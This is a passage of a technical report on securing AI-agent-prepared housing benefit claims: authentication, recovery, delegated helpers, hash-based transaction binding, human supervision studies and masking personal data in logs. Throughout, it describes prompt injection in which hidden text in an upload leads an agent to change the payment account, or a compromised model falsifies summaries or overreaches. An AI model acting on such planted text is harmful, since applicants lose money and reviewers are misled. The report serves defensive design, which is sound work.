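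Singpass treats the third factor, face verification, as an exception. According to Singpass' *The Authorization Request*, agencies need approval to require it and have paid for it since January 2026. They must also declare the type of transaction the user is authenticating for, such as linking a bank account to the national savings scheme. Singpass uses this to detect fraud. An agency can add a message of up to 100 characters, long enough to name the claim and give the last four digits of Ana's account. Corppass, the equivalent service for businesses, advises using a general label for ordinary access and a specific one for sensitive actions that need step-up authentication.

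Estonia separates signing in from signing a document most clearly. With Mobile-ID, a person enters PIN1 on their phone to sign in and PIN2 to sign a document or confirm a transaction. According to ID.ee's *Using mobile-ID*, the signature has the same legal force as a handwritten one. Someone who has stolen Ana's session, or even learned her PIN1, still cannot sign her claim. Before entering either PIN, users should check that the code on the website matches the one on their phone.

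Diia describes the same strong steps for signing in and for signing documents with Diia.Signature. A fraudster could tell Ana she was only signing in while guiding her through the steps to sign a contract, and she would have to spot the difference on the screen.

South Korea began piloting its assistant in March 2026 with about 100 types of certificate. Asia Business Daily's *Just Say "Issue My Certificate" on Naver or Kakao App* (2026) describes a user getting a residence certificate after authenticating once. A single authentication may be enough for a certificate if it is recent, but not for an agent that could also change where rent money goes.

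For Ana's claim, an Estonian-style separation between signing in and signing would be a good model, with a passkey added so that a fraudulent site couldn't relay the result.

### Repeated prompts and persuasive callers

Separate PINs haven't prevented large losses in Estonia. The Estonian Banking Association's *Prevention of fraud* reports 3,685 fraud victims in 2025 and losses of nearly €31 million, including close to €11.5 million from scam calls. Those totals include frauds that didn't involve PINs, but individual cases show how separate PINs fail.

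*A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros*, from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), describes a scam against a non-profit organisation that was expecting an electrician. A caller posing as the installer asked the victim to confirm the appointment with Smart-ID, an app that uses the same two kinds of PIN, and the victim entered PIN1. Callers posing as a police officer and a bank employee then said that someone had broken into the bank account. They repeatedly asked for PIN1 and PIN2 to "reverse" the transactions, and more than €120,000 left the account. ERR News' *Scammers getting increasingly sophisticated, €23 million taken in 2025 so far* (2025) reports the same pattern, in which scammers ask for the first PIN in one call and the second in another, supposedly from the bank.

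Some callers also threaten people who refuse. *Warning*, from the Estonian postal company Omniva, describes a scam in which the victim gets a real Smart-ID request during a call about a registered letter. If the victim declines it, the caller threatens a return fee or debt collection. Smart-ID locks the PINs after three wrong entries, which stops guessing but doesn't help when the victim enters the correct PIN.

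An attacker can also send approval prompts without calling the user. If the user has an assumed 5% chance of approving each one, 20 independent prompts would give the attacker a 64% chance of at least one approval. The sign-in service should therefore stop sending prompts after one or two refusals, warn the user through another channel, and let them report prompts they didn't start.

Better sign-in design can prevent some of these attacks. A passkey check starts on the device where Ana has the page open, or on a phone close to it, so a caller in another country cannot send her one. Estonia introduced Smart-ID+ in its state services on 26 February 2026 to connect each sign-in more closely to what the user is doing, according to RIA's *Smart-ID+ introduced on 26 February for more secure login to state e-services* (2026). Singpass began testing passkeys in June 2026, starting with iPhones, according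 to GovTech Singapore's *Singpass Launches Passkeys* (2026). Even with these measures, a caller could talk Ana through a change on the genuine portal, so the delay still matters.

### Account recovery

An attacker who cannot use Ana's passkey may claim that she has lost it. If recovery succeeds, he can register his own passkey and pass every later check. The submission token would then correctly show a recent, phishing-resistant authentication, but `auth_time` and `acr` would not show that he registered the passkey only an hour earlier.

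NIST recognises four ways to recover an account:

- a code that the user saved earlier
- a code that the service sends to a registered address
- a code that it sends to a trusted contact
- a repeat of part of the identity proofing

A saved code must contain at least 64 random bits. A code sent to an address can be as short as six digits, which allows only a million possibilities, so its safety depends on a limit on guesses, a short expiry time and the security of Ana's phone number or email. Repeating the identity proofing is only as reliable as the original process. An attacker who has collected photographs of Ana's identity card through a fraudulent site may pass a document check but should find it harder to pass a live comparison with her face.

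Recovery must always trigger a notification. Services must support at least two notification addresses. If the only electronic one is the address that received the recovery code, they must also send a letter. Without that rule, someone who had taken over Ana's email would receive both the code and the warning. NIST also allows long waits during recovery.

GOV.UK One Login and Singpass both use face checks when asking users to prove their identity again. One Login users who need to change how they receive codes may have to use an app that compares their face with their photo ID, according to *Using the GOV.UK ID Check app*. To set up the Singpass app, users enter a text-message code and then pass face verification. But they can reset a Singpass password with either one alone, so someone who controls the phone number can change the password without a face check.

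The benefits system should be notified when someone recovers an account, because otherwise an attacker needs only to get through the weakest recovery route. NIST already requires sign-in services to record the date of each recovery. If Login.gov passed that date to the benefits agency, the agency could apply the stricter rule in the table above, even if the new passkey worked.

### People who cannot complete the check

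Every stronger check will also stop some genuine applicants. *Strengthening Digital Token Setup with Singpass Face Verification*, customer advice from the Singaporean bank DBS, lists several possible causes of a failed face check: a covered face, movement, poor light, a camera below two megapixels and an outdated photo on record. A genuine applicant with a tremor, or with an old phone in a dark room, could therefore fail. A hypothetical false-rejection rate of 2% would stop 20,000 of every million genuine applicants.

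The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS, 2026) lists lack of photo ID, a small digital footprint, low digital skills or confidence, and limited internet access as barriers to proving identity at all. It offers an app, security questions on the web, a Post Office route and a new web route that doesn't need photo ID. A small digital footprint matters because security questions rely on records about a person, and someone new to the country may have few. These routes are only for proving identity, though, and an applicant who has done so at a Post Office may still lack a phone that can hold a passkey.

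There is little good evidence on how many people drop out at a submission check. GDS reports more than 15 million app downloads and more than 11 million identities issued, but the difference is not a drop-out rate, because people can download the app twice or prove their identity another way. A benefits agency could measure drop-out directly by counting challenges and the submissions that follow. If 100,000 applicants received a challenge and 94,000 submitted, the remaining 6,000 would include attackers, people who changed their minds and people who couldn't get through. The agency would have to contact a sample of the 6,000 to distinguish these groups.

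If Ana fails the check, the portal should save her draft and application date, and offer an appointment or phone call with an official who can verify her identity another way. These routes also need safeguards, since an attacker can say his camera is broken too. A sensible compromise is to accept her claim by a slower route but delay any change of payment account until an official has verified her identity.

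### Helpers, carers and legal representatives

When the check is too difficult, people often give a relative their password or phone. Suppose Ana's sister Marta signs in with Ana's password and changes the payment account. The benefit system records Ana as responsible for the change, and Ana cannot withdraw Marta's access without changing her password. Smart-ID's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells users not to share PINs even with family, and warns that their transactions are legally binding.

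Marta may only need to help Ana. *Help someone use GOV.UK One Login*, official guidance for friends, relatives and support workers, allows her to lend Ana a phone, download the app for her or hold an identity document steady. She must not enter Ana's password or security codes. She should also stay out of view during the face scan, which fails if the app detects more than one person. The scan could therefore be awkward for someone who needs another person to support their head or hold the phone.

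In 2020, Singapore let users send a sign-in code to another Singpass user who could help them, according to OODA Loop's *Singapore adds face verification, multi-user SMS to SingPass 2FA* (2020). This avoids sharing a phone, but the helper still receives a code for someone else's account.

To make decisions for Ana, Marta needs authority in her own name. The British pre-release guidance *How to check whether someone has delegated authority* (2026) distinguishes this from helping a friend fill in an online form, which gives no authority. A representative can receive authority from the person concerned, declare it because of a relationship such as parenthood, or get it from a third party with legal power, such as a court.

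The agency then has to check that Marta has authority to act for Ana and that the person signing in is Marta. Evidence of authority must identify them both and show what Marta may do, when she received permission, and any limit on time or value. An ordinary letter or PDF is weak evidence because it is easy to forge, while an entry on a properly controlled government register is stronger. The agency must also check who is signing in because someone else could have the genuine papers. The UK service for using a lasting power of attorney does this by having users sign in through GOV.UK One Login, according to *Sign in to use your lasting power of attorney*.

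For a step-up check, Marta would authenticate with her own passkey. The token would still name Ana as the subject and the agent as the actor, so it needs another field to identify Marta, and `auth_time` must record when Marta authenticated. The authorisation server should issue the token only after checking Marta's authority to act for Ana and limiting the token's permissions to match. Marta might be allowed to submit Ana's claim, but sending the money to Marta's own account would require stronger evidence and a notice to Ana or another responsible person.

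A helper's authority to act for someone must also end when the law requires it. According to LITRG, a British group that publishes tax guidance, an arrangement with the tax authority for a trusted helper or intermediary stops being effective if the taxpayer loses mental capacity. An attorney the taxpayer has already appointed would normally take over; otherwise, a court would have to appoint someone. A benefits agency needs a similar rule and a quick way to recognise the new representative, because a person who has just lost capacity may still have rent due that month.

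## Tying the applicant's approval to the exact application

The passkey check at 10:41 shows that Ana is present, but it would pass even if hidden text had led the agent to enter the account ending 7730 instead of her own.

Engineers call the missing requirement "what you see is what you sign". Ana's signature must cover the same data that the portal showed her. Fixed code must also produce the summary she checks, directly from the data the portal is about to submit. If the language model wrote the summary, the text that changed the account in the form could also make the model write 4821 in the summary.

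The *Agentic Payment Protocol* (AP2), a specification for purchases by AI agents, has the same rule. Users consent on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code with no language model. AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. Ana can still ask her agent to explain a question before she reaches this page, and the portal can label the fields in her language using translations that staff have checked.

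### How transaction binding works

For Ana's claim, transaction binding would work like this:

1. The benefit system freezes a copy of the draft, so that nobody can edit it during the check.
2. Fixed code puts the fields in a standard order and format. It adds the claim number, a random value, an expiry time and a hash of each attached file.
3. The code computes a hash of the result, which serves as a short fingerprint of the whole application.
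4. The portal shows Ana the fields on a page that the agent cannot read or change.
5. Ana checks the page and unlocks her passkey. The portal uses the hash as the passkey challenge, so her signature covers it.
6. The benefit system recomputes the hash from the application it is about to store and compares it with the signed one. It also checks the signature and the expiry time, and that nobody has used this approval before.

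The order of the fields matters because a hash depends on every character. Two systems that listed the rent and the account in different orders would get different hashes for the same claim. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which works with AP2, requires a published standard format for approvals, partly because companies store them as evidence of consent and may have to check them much later.

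Ana's application might look like this, with long values shortened:

```
{"account":"55014821","agreement":"91d0…","applicant":"user-58213",
"claim":"HB-3071","expires":"10:50","nonce":"c7e1…",
"rent":900,"rent_period":"month"}
```

If D is this text, the fingerprint is

h = SHA-256(D)

Suppose h begins with 3fa9 (the hashes here are invented) and Ana approves it. An attacker then changes the account to the one ending 7730. The benefit system recomputes the hash, gets a value beginning with b417, and refuses the claim. The attacker can't realistically restore the original hash by adjusting another field, because that would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The attacker also can't sign the new hash without Ana's device.

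The random value, called a nonce, makes each approval unique and protects the applicant's privacy. Without it, someone who had the hash and knew everything in the form except the eight-digit account number could try all 100 million possible numbers until one matched.

Binding stops changes made after approval, but there are two other ways for the wrong account to get through:

| How 7730 gets into the claim | Account Ana sees | Result |
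|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the account after she approves | 4821 | The hashes differ and the system refuses the claim |
| The agent enters it before the portal makes the summary | 7730 | The signature is valid, so Ana has to notice |
| The agent enters it, and software on her computer alters the page | 4821 | The signature is valid and the page gives her no warning |

Suppose the agent entered 7730 at 10:35. The portal freezes, hashes and displays that account correctly. Ana sees her name and the right rent, and approves. Every check passes because she signed exactly what was on the screen. Taking the account only from her verified profile would keep this change out of the form, but the agent would still have to get other answers from documents or conversation.

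A passkey prompt normally names the website but doesn't show the form, so Ana relies on her browser to show her the form's contents. Malicious software or a commercial assistant may be able to alter the page the browser displays.

### Precedents in payments and signatures

EU payment law already requires a form of binding, called dynamic linking. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the EU regulation on payment security, requires the payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates it. The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen throughout authentication. The European Commission (2018) did not prescribe a technology, so banks can use one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic proofs.

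OAuth needs an addition to do the same for Ana's claim, because a token with the permission "claim:submit" doesn't specify which version of the form the agent may submit. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a field called `authorization_details` for more precise permissions. The agent's software could send:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "housing-benefit-submission",
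  "claim": "HB-3071",
  "application_hash": "3fa9…"
}]
```

The authorisation server would show Ana that application and put the same details in the token, and the benefit system would accept the token only for an application with that hash. The draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) would let a service refuse a request and return the details that still need approval, which would fit into the step-up exchange. But the token carries the server's signature, not Ana's, so in a dispute the agency would have to rely on the server's record of what she approved.

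A qualified electronic signature provides stronger evidence. The signer uses a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider, and EU law gives the signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Anyone can later detect a change to the signed document. However, the signer may not have read it, and Diia lets a person sign several documents at once. One of Diia's examples is an employee signing a leave request through a company chatbot.

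AP2 is the closest model for an agent. The merchant signs the checkout, which describes what the user is about to buy. The user's approval, called a mandate, contains a hash of that signed checkout, and a linked mandate covers the payment. A benefit system could similarly sign Ana's draft before she approves it, so that neither side could later substitute another version. AP2 notes that when a user approves the final purchase in person, the merchant and the trusted screen can often communicate directly. The portal should likewise fetch the draft directly from the benefit system, not through the agent.

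In AP2's autonomous mode, the user signs a set of limits in advance and the agent approves a purchase within them. This would be a poor fit for benefits because Ana has to declare that the facts in her claim are true, and she can't do that for facts she hasn't seen.

Dynamic linking is also less helpful for a long form than for a payment. The hash is the same length for 60 answers as for two, but Ana has far more to check. Banks have a similar difficulty with batches of payments, where the code must cover the total amount and the specified payees. A questioner pointed out to the European Banking Authority (EBA) that one batch might contain thousands of account numbers. A benefit form doesn't even have a total that would reveal a wrong figure, so the agency has to choose which answers to show Ana first.

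### Whether people notice a changed answer

Some banks text customers the details of a payment and rely on customers to check them. Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang (2010), in *Display Security for Online Transactions*, reported that 21% of users in their earlier experiment missed a change to half the digits of the account number. When only one digit in eight changed, 61% of the attacks succeeded. They did not give the number of participants. Changing the last four digits of Ana's account number from 4821 to 7730 would alter half of its eight digits, if the attacker's account shared the first four.

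Some voting machines are a closer parallel to a long form, because the voter makes many choices on a screen and then has one chance to check a printed ballot. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues recruited 241 people for a mock election and secretly altered one choice on every printed ballot. Without prompting, 40% looked over the printout and 6.6% reported the error. Spoken reminders raised detection to 14% on average. When participants received a reminder after voting and a written list of candidates to vote for, 73% of those who followed the list reported the error.

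In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) told 64 people to look for differences on printed ballots and let them keep their lists. The participants made four mistakes in 1,440 choices. The study's design implies that about 224 choices were altered, of which participants missed three. Checking took 57 seconds for a ballot with five choices and almost four minutes for one with 40.

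Few people spend that long unless asked. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a study in a real polling place, where half the voters did not inspect their ballots. The others looked at a ballot with 18 contests for an average of 3.9 seconds. When researchers asked voters to review an unmarked copy just after voting, most did not notice that contests were wrong or missing.

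The portal should therefore tell Ana to compare the form with her bank card and tenancy agreement, and give her time to do it. It should also show blank fields, such as "Children in the household: none entered", because an omission is hard to spot in a list of completed fields.

Even a low reporting rate can expose an attack on many applicants. If each victim has a 6.6% chance of reporting the wrong account, and the reports are independent, the chance of at least one report from 50 victims is

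1 − (1 − 0.066)⁵⁰ ≈ 97%

This helps only if the agency looks for similar claims after the first report instead of just correcting one form. It does little for Ana if she is the only target.

### How people supervise AI agents

People also miss most attacks when an agent they trust presents the result. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised, for example through a hidden note in a CV. 8.6% noticed something unusual when they were warned at the start, 20.0% when a reminder appeared beside each reply, and 25.0% when an alert interrupted the task. Participants considered a medical task the most serious, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

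Asking for approval more often doesn't solve this. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's article about its programming agent, describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, the company reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests were probably safe.

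A more informative test used dangerous commands. Testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to Hyrax's report of Anthropic's figures. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to support making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in the classifier doing better. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, perhaps because people examine a whole plan more carefully than a single step.

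The wording of approval prompts matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt did not explain what the command would do.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that letting people write their own rules did not protect them. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of those seven. People who set rules in advance mostly chose "ask me", and then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The trial tested overreach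 rather than attacks, and some of the agent's actions looked helpful, but the result is still a reason for the agency to set the rules on payment accounts itself.

More informative screens do help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four designs on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. In one example, the user allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copied the full invoices into the file. The recipient and file name looked normal, so a reviewer could spot the problem only by knowing where the contents came from.

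| What the screen shows | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

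The gain from the last change is uncertain because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Even the best screen let through nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues let their monitoring software block actions without asking anyone. For one agent, this cut the share of unsafe actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. Fixed checks should therefore remove as many errors as possible before Ana sees the form.

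### Remedies for a mistaken approval

The agency can help Ana notice a wrong answer on the page, or give her more chances to catch it later.

| Remedy | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting risky fields | Ana would recognise the wrong value | The page is false, or she believes the value |
| Confirmation through a second channel | Software has altered the page on her computer | She doesn't read the message, or a caller coaches her |
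| Waiting period for a new account | Someone discovers the fraud within days | Nobody notices, or an honest applicant needs money now |
| Receipt and withdrawal | Ana finds the mistake later | The money has already gone |

Good evidence for highlighting comes from cryptocurrency wallets, which ask users to sign data that few can read. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) added plain-language summaries and risk labels to a simulated wallet. Approval of a request for unlimited spending fell from 36.5% to 9.8%, and approval of a phishing request fell from 32.7% to 17.7%. Users also approved more of the low-risk requests, so the labels did not simply make them refuse everything. The study recruited 128 people, although its percentages and some of its statistical tests correspond to a sample of 103.

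Some of Qin and Duan's participants found the screen crowded, and others wanted to know why a request was rated "medium" risk. Ana's page should therefore highlight only a few fields and give a reason for each, such as "This account is new" or "This rent comes from your agreement and differs from the figure you typed". Fixed rules should choose which fields to highlight, because a compromised model could leave out the payment account.

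The portal can also ask Ana to type the last four digits from her bank card, so she doesn't have to compare the numbers by eye. If she types 4821 and the form contains 7730, ordinary code stops the submission. Alzomai and colleagues proposed automating the comparison with a phone camera, but the phone converted the payment details into valid text in only 49 of 60 attempts. Typing four digits is simpler, though it won't help if someone has persuaded her that 7730 is the right account.

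For the second channel, the benefit system could send the account number and the rent to an app on Ana's phone. The system must take these from the stored draft and send them without going through the agent or the browser. A long form is impractical to check in a message, so the message should include only the answers an attacker would profit from changing. This adds less protection if Ana is already using the portal on the same phone.

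The seven-day delay for account changes is useful here because it works even if Ana isn't paying attention at 10:41. People who keep using a verified account don't have to wait.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners and found that they cared whether they could undo an agent's action and work out afterwards what had happened. A receipt can help with both. Fixed code should send it to a contact address that Ana registered before the claim. The receipt should list her answers, the last four digits of the account, the time of approval and the hash, and explain how to stop the claim.

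Stopping a payment should be easier than redirecting one. A link in the receipt could let Ana pause the claim immediately, while restarting it would require her passkey. Someone else might use the link to delay her rent money, so an official should contact her promptly after a pause. If she withdraws the claim to correct it, she should keep her original application date.

If Ana disputes the claim months later, investigators can recompute the hash from the stored application and compare it with her signature and the receipt. A match shows that nobody has changed the application since she approved it, so they can investigate how the account ending 7730 got into the draft. The match doesn't show that she noticed the account. Alzomai and colleagues argued that banks should not hold customers responsible for every payment they confirm if many customers cannot do the check reliably. By the same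 reasoning, a benefits agency should not refuse to replace Ana's stolen rent money just because her signature is valid.

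## Masking personal data in prompts and logs

To find out how the account ending 7730 got into Ana's draft, an investigator needs a record of what the agent read and did. The same record holds much of what a thief would want to know about her. A service that lets an agent prepare a claim could log all of these:

| Record | Example from Ana's claim | Why the agency might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | "I've split up with my partner and can't cover the rent" | To see what she asked for |
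| Uploaded file | The tenancy agreement | As evidence, and to look for hidden text |
| Extracted text | Everything the tool read from the file | To see what reached the model |
| Tool calls | The request to fill in the payment account | To trace a wrong answer to its source |
| Model outputs | "Your form is ready to check" | To find and correct bad advice |
| Access token | The token that let the agent draft | No reason, because its serial number is enough |
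| Approval | The hash, signature and time | To prove what she approved |

If the agency refuses Ana's claim, she may need the conversation to show on appeal that the assistant told her to skip a question. Fraud investigators need the tool calls. Staff who repair errors need to know which other claims the same fault affected, and security staff look for people rehearsing attacks.

Logging full requests can store the same personal data many times. The software sends the whole conversation so far to the model at every call, so if Ana gives her account number and ten more calls follow, the log contains the number ten times. The model supplier may hold the same ten copies, and error reports and backups may hold more, so a thief could get the number from whichever copy is least protected. The portal can avoid much of this duplication by logging only what is new in each request.

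### Leaks of AI conversations

Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web link and working keys to an empty cloud account, so the researchers could tell which prompt had leaked if anyone opened the link or tried the keys. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported breaches at three companies that run AI models for others. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reported that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the keys within hours.

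Some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" setting, which is supposed to stop a provider from routinely storing prompts after processing them. The setting can't stop an intruder from copying prompts as they arrive, and a provider's own security tools can also undermine it. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that monitoring software at the AI company MiniMax extracted web links from requests, including some with the zero-retention setting, stored the links in security logs and opened some of them. If a portal sent the model a link to Ana's tenancy agreement instead of the text, and the link worked without a sign-in, similar software could fetch the whole file.

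OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to many such providers. In response to the findings, it removed three of them and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the access points that providers offer for particular models. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) adds that some of the 125 withdrawals were only precautionary and that the research showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

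A government that buys directly from a model's developer is less exposed because fewer companies handle each prompt, but it should still test the supplier's promises. An agency could copy Dragos's method by sending invented claims with unique links through its own service. An unexplained visit to a link would reveal that someone had read the prompt, and a visit weeks later would suggest that someone had kept it.

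Consumer chatbots have leaked conversations in simpler ways. In January 2026, one person accessed more than 300 million chats from the app Chat & Ask AI, according to Make Tech Easier's *Think Your AI Chats Are Private?*. In July, conversations that people had shared from Anthropic's Claude appeared in Google results, some reportedly with names and addresses (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*).

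Personal data can also leak through advertising and analytics software. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, mostly from the research institute IMDEA Networks, examined nine conversational AI services. All nine used at least one outside advertising or tracking service. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps sent outside companies data such as conversation URLs, titles, prompts or screenshots, often with an identifier that persisted between visits.

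In *LeakyLM*, the commentator ndurner objected to an earlier IMDEA report on the same subject, which acknowledged having no evidence that trackers had read conversations. He argued that only Grok and some configurations of Perplexity leaked a web address that could open the content. His objection fairly limits the earlier findings, but a conversation's title can be revealing by itself. An advertiser would learn a good deal about Ana from the title "Housing benefit after leaving my husband". A government portal does not need advertising trackers, and it can give conversations neutral titles and addresses that open only for the person signed in.

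### Diia.AI's data path

Ukraine designed its assistant to keep personal data away from the language model altogether. Lviv IT Cluster's *Diia.AI* (2025) sets out the path that a request takes, as the company Kitsoft built it with the digital ministry:

1. The user signs in and types a request.
2. A filter removes names, addresses, document numbers and other identifiers.
3. The model receives only the substance, such as that the user wants to open a business, and produces a response.
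4. The Diia system adds the user's personal data to the response inside its own protected network.

This works well for an income certificate because the model only has to recognise which certificate the user wants, and the government system already has the signed-in user's identity and income.

Fedorov, the minister responsible, writes in *Diia.AI* that the service combines a local system with Google's cloud and its Gemini 2.0 Flash model, and that the cloud model cannot reach data from state registries. OECD's *Diia AI Assistant* (2025) repeats this, but Ukraine's contact point supplied the entry. All three accounts come from people who built or launched the service, and none gives an error rate for the filter. Shielding the registries also does not protect personal details that users type. If Ana mentions her sister's illness in the chat, the privacy of that detail depends on the filter.

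Masking is harder when the model needs the content of a document. The OECD entry describes an assistant that helps people whose homes were damaged in the war upload photographs and apply to a commission. Those photographs could go straight to the officials without passing through the model. But Ana's agent has to find the rent in her agreement, and a request reduced to "the user wants housing benefit" leaves that out.

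The agency could run the quarantined model, which reads the documents, on its own servers, so that the full agreement never reaches the cloud. If Ana wants an explanation of a clause, the agency could send only that clause to the cloud model, with names and addresses masked. An agency that cannot run its own model has to either let the supplier see the agreement or ask Ana to type in the figures herself.

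### Five ways to mask an entry

Suppose the agent entered the wrong account at 10:35, after reading Ana's upload. The log entry could look like this in its original form and after each kind of masking:

```
Original          Ana       account=55017730   source=upload-2
Deletion          [removed] account=[removed]  source=upload-2
Partial masking   A**       account=****7730   source=upload-2
Placeholders      PERSON_1  account=ACCOUNT_2  source=upload-2
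Pseudonymisation  P-7c41    account=A-e09b     source=upload-2
Field encryption  x8Qd...   account=Zk83...    source=upload-2
```

Every version still shows that the value came from the upload, which is the most useful fact in the entry and identifies nobody. The methods differ in what else an investigator can work out:

| Method | Is it the account Ana gave? | Do other claims use it? | What is the full number? |
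|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Partial masking | No, since hers ends 4821 | Only a guess, since accounts can share four digits | Unknown |
| Consistent placeholders | No, since hers is ACCOUNT_1 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Pseudonymisation | No, since hers has another code | Yes or no, by searching for the code | Available from the key store |
| Field encryption | Needs the key | Needs the key | Needs the key |

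Consistent placeholders give each person or account one label throughout a conversation. They suit prompts because a model can still follow a letter in which PERSON_1 rents from PERSON_2. The numbering restarts with each conversation, so nobody can use the labels to link claims made in different conversations.

Pseudonymisation makes that connection possible. If an attacker has poisoned a letting agency's template, the code A-e09b will appear in many claims, and an investigator can count them without seeing any account numbers. The codes must either be random, with the list that matches them to accounts kept in a separate system, or depend on a secret key. A plain hash would not hide the account number, because a thief could hash every possible number and look for a match, as with an approval hash that has no nonce. The claim number HB-3071 is also a pseudonym, since anyone with access to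 the benefit system can look up whose claim it is.

Encrypting individual fields hides their values, but the same value normally encrypts to a different result each time, so an investigator has to decrypt two entries to compare them. Encryption also makes deletion easier, because if the agency encrypts each claim's fields with a separate key, destroying that key makes the fields unreadable in every backup at once.

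Pseudonyms are probably the best choice for tool calls. The log can omit the full account number because the benefit system keeps it with the approved application, and the agency can restrict who may reverse a pseudonym. Placeholders are enough for most conversation text.

### Passwords, one-time codes and tokens

Investigators don't need Ana's password, her one-time codes or a working access token, so the software should discard them, along with session cookies and account recovery codes, before it writes to the log. Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* describes a leak in which stolen access tokens could have let attackers take over accounts and read chat histories. Logging the token's serial number instead lets investigators match an action to a token without being able to use the token.

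The software should keep sensitive data out of prompts and logs by omitting whole fields, such as the part of a web request that carries the token. Tools that try to detect sensitive data in text are a poor substitute. In *PIIBench* (2026), which combined several public datasets, general-purpose tools for recognising names and organisations scored zero on passwords, software keys and account numbers.

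Ana might still type her password into the chat, where it isn't in a separate field that can be left out of the logs. If the portal detects this, it should tell her to change the password so that any logged copy no longer works.

### How well detectors find personal data

Ordinary code can mask an account number in a tool call exactly, because the number is in a labelled field. Messages and documents have no such labels, so the service needs software that finds personal data in running text. The oldest kind uses patterns, such as eight digits near the word "account". Newer detectors are small language models that score whether each token belongs to a name, an address or some other category. A large model can also find personal data by following written instructions.

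OpenAI reported that its Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download, found 98.04% of the personal data in a standard test set, and that about 94% of what it flagged was correct. The filter did much worse in *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), a harder test of five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. The types classed as "highly sensitive" included health, religion and date of birth.

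| Detector | Kind | F1, all data | Highly sensitive data found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and name recognition | 0.195 | 7% |
| GLiNER | Small model | 0.320 | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Small model | 0.512 | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | Large model | 0.597 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Large model | 0.636 | 77% |

Privacy Filter's two results differ partly because it has only eight broad categories to match against 51. Test sets also differ in what they label as personal data. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) gives the example of a payment card number with only the last four digits visible, which some datasets label as personal data and others don't. Hsu and Berlin also found sentences in which only the label suggested that a string of characters was a passport number. A high score can therefore mean that a detector has learned one dataset's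 labeling conventions. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) recommends using the filter as one component of a larger privacy system.

In Vats and colleagues' test, detection rates differed most for shortened identifiers, such as initials or the last digits of a number. Presidio found 2% of them, while GPT-4.1 found 78% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. But a benefits agency can't send Ana's messages to a commercial model for masking, because the supplier would receive the data the agency wants to hide. The agency would have to run a capable model on its own servers, which would cost more than running a small detector.

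Applicants who write in less widely used languages may get weaker protection. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) reported F1 scores in Polish of 0.26 for ordinary name recognition, 0.49 for a large model and 0.60 for RECAP, a combined method. Across all the languages tested, even RECAP missed about 40% of the personal data, so its results would be a poor basis for a privacy promise. The comparison also favours RECAP, because its designers built it for the types of data in the test.

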